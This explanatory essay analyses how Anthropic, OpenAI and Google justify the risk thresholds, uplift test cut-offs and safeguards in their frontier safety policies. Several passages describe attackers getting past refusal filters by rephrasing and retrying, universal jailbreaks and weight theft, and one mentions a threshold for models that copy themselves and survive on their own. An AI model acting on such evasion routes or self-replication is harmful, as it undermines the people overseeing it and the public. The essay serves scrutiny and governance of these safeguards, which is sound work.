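# How frontier AI companies justify their risk thresholds, and who can contest them

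## What is a risk threshold, and which decisions does it contain?

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The usual worries are that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that AI might speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies were voluntary at first, but lawmakers have since built on them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework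 that describes their thresholds.

Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*, each describing a level of model ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic pairs this threshold with a *safeguard tier*, or set of protections, known as ASL-3. It includes filters that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

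The wording does little to show whether that line is in the right place. It leaves open how much help is "significant", why the standard is an undergraduate degree and not a doctorate, what a model would have to do in a test before Anthropic concluded that it had this ability, and why these particular filters should be enough. These questions need different kinds of answers, and different people are able to answer each one.

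### What a threshold measures

Companies and governments have mostly considered setting thresholds for three quantities: the computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities, and the risk it poses.

A *compute threshold* is a set number of arithmetical operations used in training a model. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government above 10^26. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it long before there is a model to test. But compute is only indirectly related to harm. Better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms can all raise a model's abilities without raising its compute, a weakness that *Intolerable Risk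 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some small dangerous models and catch some large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

A *risk threshold*, in the strict sense, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation regulators similarly set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most principled kind of threshold because it limits harm itself, which is what people care about.

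It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to estimate the probability. Aviation regulators have accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that neither exists for AI, and that it is difficult to model how general-purpose AI interacts with a whole society. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

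Capability thresholds are popular mostly because they fall between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A company can test whether a model gives accurate laboratory instructions much more easily than it can estimate how many deaths those instructions will cause, and the test result is more closely related to those deaths than the size of the training run is. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise".

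The drawback of this compromise is that risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. The same ability could therefore be tolerable one year and intolerable the next. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. They thought this might make thresholds too strict. It could presumably also make one threshold much stricter than another without anyone being able to tell, because a threshold set without a likelihood has no stated level of risk.

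Less common variants include outcome-based thresholds and "red lines". To set an outcome-based threshold, as Meta has done, a company identifies a catastrophe and a set of scenarios leading to it, then assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. Red lines usually mark abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. The terms are not used consistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for the ability and its safeguards together. It helps to separate the two because a company can correctly identify a dangerous ability but misjudge which safeguards would contain it.

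### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the broadest public promise about thresholds. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would check whether its models had breached the thresholds and how close they were. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, was below the thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk below them, it would not develop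 or deploy the model at all.

The signatories also agreed that thresholds should come with "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of intolerable situations. Companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should explain how, *if at all*, outsiders such as academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework. Under the definitions, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to contest one.

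The list is fairly demanding on paper, but the commitments are voluntary, and nobody is appointed to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Each company can also define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. So a company can promise to keep risk below an intolerable level, list some capabilities, and never state what level of risk it considers intolerable.

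### Four decisions inside one threshold

That missing statement is one of four decisions that go into any capability threshold with safeguards attached, whether or not the company writes them all down. An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how they fit together. Suppose a company fears that its next model will help criminals shut off a city's water supply.

The company first has to decide how much of this harm is tolerable. It settles on a limit under which the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that attackers cut off a large city's water for a week. This limit is a value judgement that no experiment could have produced, so a resident of the city who preferred 0.01 would not be making a factual mistake. To set the limit, the company had to weigh the model's benefits against the possible harm, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and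 choose how cautious to be about what it didn't know. Koessler and colleagues identify these as the trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk.

Next comes a causal claim, about which ability would bring about that much harm. The company estimates that 100 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. For chances this small,

added yearly risk ≈ number of groups × (chance with the model − chance without it).

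The model therefore reaches the 0.1-point limit when it doubles each group's chance, to 2 in 100,000. This increase in a person's chance of success is called *uplift*. The company's engineers believe the hard step is getting from the utility's office computers to the controllers that run the pumps. They also believe a model able to guide an ordinary IT worker through that step would more than double the chance of success, so the company makes that ability its capability threshold.

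Now suppose there are really 1,000 such groups. An uplift of only 10% then reaches the same limit, so the threshold is far too permissive. The mistake is in the company's estimate of the number of groups, and nobody's values have changed.

The measurement claim is about what test result would reveal the ability. The company can't watch real criminals use the model, so it builds a replica of a utility's network and has the model try to reach the pump controllers 50 times. It picks 10 successes as the *test cut-off*, the score it will treat as showing that the model has reached the threshold. The model succeeds 6 times, which is below the cut-off but compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 6% to 24%, a range that includes the 20% the company was worried about. The model might also have done better with more time or better tools, and the replica may be easier or harder than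 a real utility. Whether an ambiguous score should count as "below" depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, so the measurement claim also involves a value judgement.

Suppose the engineers give the model better tools, it succeeds 14 times, and the company accepts that it has crossed the line. The company then has to make an engineering claim about which safeguards are enough. It estimates that the unprotected model would multiply each group's chance of success by ten, which adds about 0.9 percentage points of yearly risk. To bring the added risk down to the limit of 0.1 points, the safeguards have to remove roughly eight ninths of it. If each group asks only once, a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests leaves about 0.045 points, well under the limit. But if attackers can rephrase and retry, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, about 64% of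 groups will get through within 20 attempts. The residual risk is then nearly 0.6 points, about six times the limit.

Careful work on one of these decisions doesn't make up for a mistake in another. For example, designing an excellent test doesn't correct the mistake of choosing the wrong ability to test.

Industry publications suggest that none of the four is close to settled. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists four areas of unfinished work: better threat modelling (working out the paths from a model to a harm), standard methods for assessing capabilities, ways to validate safeguards, and acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit. The trade-offs are the only item that the Forum says requires public discourse. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards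 will then be needed. That is quite possibly correct, given how fast the models change. As a result, outsiders can read the capability threshold in advance, but they have to wait for much of the measurement and engineering reasoning until a model is already near it.

### Placing the line and judging a crossing

Two critics might both call for stronger safeguards on the model that scored 6 out of 50, but for different reasons. One objects to the threshold itself, because 0.1 points is too much risk or because there are 1,000 criminal groups and not 100. The other accepts the threshold but thinks the engineers gave the model too little time, and that it has already crossed the threshold. These objections call for different evidence. No further test of the model could answer the first critic, while the second needs the test results and probably access to the model.

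A dispute from November 2026 was of the second sort. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-driven acceleration of AI research, and is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier pace. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR then examined non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met,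 based on what it expected from future models. The dispute was about whether the pace of progress had doubled. Whether the threshold should be a factor of 2, rather than 1.5 or 3, is a separate question that a more precise estimate would not help answer.

Anthropic also handles the two matters separately. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk assessment. Moving a threshold means changing the policy, which the board must approve in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on the evidence and reasoning in its risk assessments. Its list of topics for them does not include where the thresholds are set, although nothing appears to stop a reviewer from raising it.

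In 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded one. They also agreed that thresholds should be justified, but reached no consensus on how to justify any specific one.

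The distinction is least clear at the test cut-off. Suppose that after the model's 14 successes, the company had decided that its replica network was unrealistically easy and raised the cut-off from 10 to 15. The model would be back below the published threshold, but the threshold's wording would be the same, so someone comparing the old and new policies would not see the change. The company might be right about the replica, but it would have raised the cut-off knowing which result it needed.

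## What reasons do the published policies give for their thresholds and safeguards?

AI companies give only brief reasons for where they set their biological, chemical and cyber thresholds. They mostly name a harm that a model above the threshold could contribute to, without explaining how they got from that harm to that particular threshold.

The three most relevant policies are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is the current version of the Google DeepMind policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

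The table paraphrases each threshold. "CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Reason given | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Potential for catastrophic damage | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
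| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Scarce expertise is now the main barrier | Evidence that it is the main barrier |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats | Terrorist attacks become likelier and more frequent | How much likelier |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without people | Millions of deaths, with few defences available | How likely such an attack would be |
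| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | The balance could tip from defenders to attackers | How far it may tip |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or run novel attacks given only a broad goal | A single actor could cause a catastrophe | How many systems are "many" |
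| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | This is the least ability that opens a main path to severe harm | What counts as severe, and which paths |
| Google, CBRN tracked level | Help the same actors enough to create a material risk of lesser harm | Significant risks can arise below the main threshold | Where "significant" ends and "severe" begins |
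| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Same as for CBRN level 1 | Same as for CBRN level 1 |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and gives no reason for the omission. Anthropic does promise to explain its choice of threats to assess in each *risk report*, a periodic document in which it argues how risky its models are.

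### The size of the harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines *severe harm* as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, the figures in California's SB 53. Yet OpenAI describes the two highest levels of biological and chemical ability in the same words in both documents.

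This suggests that neither number determined where the thresholds sit. If OpenAI had derived its High threshold from thousands of casualties, then starting from 50 should have given it a lower one. One description could still reasonably serve both documents, because a novice who manages to make a known agent might kill 60 people or 6,000. The size of the harm would then justify putting biological weapons on the list, but not drawing the line at novices rather than at, say, trained microbiologists.

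Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways. Suppose "severe" means 1,000 deaths, and a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The added expected harm is one death. The model is far below the threshold if the *expected* harm has to be severe, but it has crossed the threshold if adding some expected harm from severe events is enough. Google doesn't define "severe" in the framework, so a critic would struggle to argue that a given model has crossed the threshold.

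Anthropic also mostly avoids numbers, and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for things like existential threats. Its one concrete comparison, in a footnote, restricts the novel-weapons threshold mainly to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The comparison makes the scale of harm easy to picture but is vague about probability.

Severity also helps decide which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It credits Meta's framework as an influence on this list. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit these criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that the need for a response from society doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Because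 a harm must be measurable, even a very large danger can go without a threshold if it is hard to test for. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

### Uplift, and the baseline for it

Most of the thresholds depend on uplift, which is measured by comparing the model with some alternative. For its biological threshold, OpenAI uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. It names no baseline for known weapons.

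None of the companies explains its choice of baseline, although there is a good argument for using a fixed one. Suppose each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the model before. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see five small increases, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5. Comparing every model with the same baseline would show the full increase.

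A fixed baseline doesn't show whether restricting a model does any good once other models offer the same help. That depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. OpenAI and Google consider marginal risk later, when they decide which safeguards are enough. A rival's release can therefore lead them to weaken the protections that a capability threshold calls for, though it can't move a model back below the threshold.

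The thresholds use words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficient" without giving an amount. As the water-supply example showed, the same uplift can be tolerable or intolerable depending on how many people are trying to cause harm. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control. If so, it has numbers that bear directly on where to set the thresholds, but it doesn't include them in the document.

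The companies also don't say why they concentrate on people with modest skills. Presumably it is because there are many such people, and because experts need less help. That is plausible, but it depends on how many novices have both the wish and the persistence to build a weapon, which is an empirical question.

### Replacing scarce experts

The best-developed reason in any of these policies is Anthropic's reason for its novel weapons threshold. Anthropic claims that the main barrier to developing such weapons is a shortage of people who know how. It describes a team that has everything else, such as millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Today this team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("hundreds", according to a footnote). A model that could do the specialist's job, from designing the agent to dispersing it, would remove the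 barrier.

An outsider can contest this argument without access to the model. A biologist could reply that people with laboratory skills are scarcer than expert designers, or that the main obstacle is testing an agent without being caught. Either point, if correct, would show that the threshold is in the wrong place. But the policy includes no evidence for Anthropic's claim. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, and the only reason it gives in the changelog is that the new version should "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the change.

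OpenAI's Critical threshold addresses a similar risk, but it concerns a model that enables someone who is already an expert to develop something new. A model that was useful only to the world's few leading specialists could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Neither company discusses this difference.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber also rests on scarcity. If the labour of skilled hackers currently limits attacks, a model that automates the work lets the same criminals attack many more targets. Defenders can automate too, but OpenAI fears that attackers might gain more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber".

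### Expert advice and precaution

Some of the reasoning rests on unpublished advice. OpenAI writes that it draws, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. It also writes that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models. Google involves internal and external experts "as needed" when it assesses how close a model is to a threshold. In their policies, none of the companies name the people who advised on a threshold, or report what they were asked or how far they disagreed.

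Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of the step at which would-be bioterrorists usually fail would help them. But disclosing that nine of a company's twelve advisers wanted a stricter threshold, for example, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Precaution is a reason for acting before the evidence is complete. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This *rule-out standard* puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI applied it on 7 August 2026 to Astra, a then-unreleased model, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.

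Google sets early-warning "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous level so that a model doesn't cross that level between two rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer so that models could grow considerably after testing without becoming dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to confidently predict the precise buffer needed. It also acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

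In the same revision, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. A provisional threshold is sensible when nobody knows the right one, but in a published table it looks as firm as a threshold backed by years of evidence.

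### Which thieves the safeguards should stop

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to prevent both misuse by customers and theft of the weights, because a thief can remove the protections. The usual measure of security against theft comes from RAND, a US research organisation that has defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 2 should stop professionals who attack opportunistically, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 those groups' top-priority operations. Google adopts the goals of these levels but not RAND's list of specific measures, which RAND warned against treating as a complete standard.

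Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for both CBRN and cyber. This is RAND's Level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures may include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers.

Google says it does not set a higher security level for CBRN risks because the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to have a criminal syndicate's ability to steal it. This reasoning assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A more capable group could steal the weights and put them online, where anyone could download them. Google mentions the danger of leaks in the paragraph before it gives this reason.

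Google reasons differently about cyber. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that the benefit of higher security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation, but gives no figure for either. The argument also depends on defenders adapting quickly, and OpenAI's High threshold is based on the danger that they might not.

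These levels are recommendations, and Google can instead accept a model's security as adequate if, for example, it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI lists practices for High models, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and independent audits, but does not specify which class of attacker they should defeat.

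In May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of insiders covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning that Anthropic did not promise to stop them from stealing a model. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

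Anthropic reasoned that protecting against employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much, because there were relatively few of them. The biological threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around the filters) than through theft.

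The first half of this argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker. A single theft followed by a leak would give everyone an unguarded model, so the risk depends on the chance that at least one of those employees steals the weights. If 50 people could steal them and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 5%. Those numbers are made up, and the true chance may be far lower. But Anthropic offered no estimate, and the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company had learned something about insiders or had found the old standard difficult to meet.

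### What does it mean to "sufficiently minimize" a risk?

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To apply this standard, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen and choose safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the case and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

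In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as good enough in practice, but the framework doesn't specify which results would meet that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards because they generally specify no level of assurance and so don't amount to much of a commitment.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, it had still not updated the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the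 company would "evolve" the framework. It also described new rules for isolating and monitoring models, a two-week pause in some training, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run.

OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI worked out the new rules for a model it already had, so nobody outside the company could compare Astra's safeguards with a standard set beforehand. One could still fairly regard the rules as the missing standard, and the delays as a real sacrifice by OpenAI.

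The published evidence has the same gap. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. The real figure should be much lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters, monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI's announcement includes neither an overall figure nor the refusal rate that would have been too low.

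### Why Anthropic stopped promising an absolute standard

Until February 2026, Anthropic's written policy was that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this rule with two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do itself. The second lists its recommendations for what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

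For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry-wide recommendations, and the company expects to keep meeting the industry-wide criteria. For novel weapons, the two differ more. The industry-wide recommendation is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to obtain a dangerous model, which would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's Level 4. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to help policymakers detect and respond to such threats. Anthropic does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation for novel weapons, as it does for known ones.

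Anthropic justifies the change with a collective-action argument. Because the total risk from AI depends on every developer, a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on with weak protections. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

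The argument depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the yearly risk that a company's own models add, *d* the extra risk from rivals who take over its customers and its place at the frontier if it stops, and *b* the reduction in risk that it would have achieved through its safety work and influence. Stopping makes the world safer only if

*r* > *d* + *b*.

Suppose that *r* is 2 percentage points and *d* is 1.5. The company does more good by continuing if *b* is 1, but it should stop if *b* is 0.2. So someone can accept Anthropic's logic and still think that it should pause, because they doubt that its influence on the industry is worth that much. The company that estimates *b* also stands to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the estimate.

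A deeper difficulty is that every developer can make the same calculation. Suppose three companies each add 2 points of risk, and each believes that the other two would replace most of its contribution if it stopped. All three carry on and the total is 6 points, although all of them might prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic recognises this problem and therefore calls for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer. Until such bodies exist, each company can still use the argument to justify continuing.

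An unconditional promise might also have been part of the solution. If rivals can see that a company will stop at a certain line no matter what, they have less reason to fear that stopping there themselves would give it the lead. Exceptions weaken that reassurance. But rivals won't be reassured by a promise they expect the company to break under pressure, and Anthropic could reasonably say that it preferred commitments it would actually keep.

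The new plans include some concrete targets. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Goals like this are public and fairly easy to check, but Anthropic describes them as goals it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. Reaching one also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

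### How much can a rival's behaviour excuse?

Anthropic attaches conditions to arguments from marginal risk. If it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements correspond roughly to *d* and *b*. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

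A separate appendix describes when Anthropic will delay for safety. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

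Both commitments are narrow. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger either delay. The second commitment also requires strong evidence about all competitors, so one reckless company at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from it. The collective-action argument applies in that situation, so the appendix is consistent, but that is also when the public would most want somebody to hold back. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

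OpenAI has kept its general standard and added an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

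OpenAI's exception is tighter in one respect, because OpenAI has to wait for a rival to act, while Anthropic gave up its absolute standard in anticipation. Anthropic could have written a similar exception. But OpenAI can easily be "more protective" than a rival that has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is freely available, since a second one then adds less risk.

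OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI requires a public acknowledgement when it uses the exception, but it does not state the same requirement for ordinary judgements. An outsider might therefore never learn that a rival's weak safeguards had changed the group's judgement.

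Google relies on this quieter approach throughout. If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker protections, Google can count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk, without any special approval or announcement. Google also shares Anthropic's premise and says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier field adopts them.

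Anthropic's recent decision to pause the general release of new advanced models is in some tension with the idea that a careful developer would lose too much by slowing down alone. The pause, announced on 30 November 2026, was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced it, argues that the risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Pausing general release is a smaller step than pausing development and gives up less of a company's position at the frontier, but it suggests that Anthropic has more room to act alone than a reader of version 3.0 might have guessed.

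## How were the test cut-offs for biological and cyber risk chosen?

Before a company can judge whether a model gives "significant" help to a novice, someone has to define "significant" as a number. Anthropic has published several such numbers for biological weapons, but not the reasoning behind the most important ones. OpenAI bases its biological cut-offs for help to novices on experts' test scores, but doesn't explain why those scores mark the point of danger. For novel biological threats, it relies largely on expert opinion. When OpenAI judged the cyberattack risk of its Astra model, it gave no numerical cut-off and relied largely on what the model had broken into.

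### How an uplift trial works

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with about as much skill as the attackers they are worried about, and split them at random into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, which resembles part of the work of making a weapon but produces nothing dangerous. The control group has only the internet. The other group also has the model, usually a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. Graders score everyone's work, and the researchers divide one group's result by the other's:

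uplift ratio = result with the model ÷ result without it.

The ratio depends partly on who counts as a novice and what task they are given. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) included ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, but also 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. Testing a written plan is cheap and safe, but it can't show whether the plan's author could carry it out in a laboratory. The same ratio can also describe very different changes. For example, it is 3 whether a model raises success from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

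These trials take far more effort than giving a model a set of questions, and few companies had published one by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of the seven companies it compares, Anthropic.

### The trial behind Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the evidence in the model's system card, the report a company publishes alongside a new model.

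Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. A third group used Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, and scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

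For this trial, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk. It attributes both cut-offs to "our threat analysis" but doesn't say how many attackers it assumed, how much harm it was willing to tolerate, or how it derived the cut-offs from those assumptions. Anthropic explains that written plans are a much weaker test than real attacks, and that it kept a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative. It mentions a probabilistic model for translating test results into real-world uplift, but doesn't include the model in the card.

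The upper cut-off is particularly puzzling because it may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If the top score was 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, however dangerous the model was. The scale may have gone higher, or Anthropic may have worked out the cut-off for some other measure, such as the chance of a successful attack. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic could probably publish the range of possible scores without helping anyone build a weapon.

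Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the lower cut-off of 2.8, so the model would have passed this test if Anthropic had applied the cut-off mechanically. Anthropic instead judged the result too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for ASL-3.

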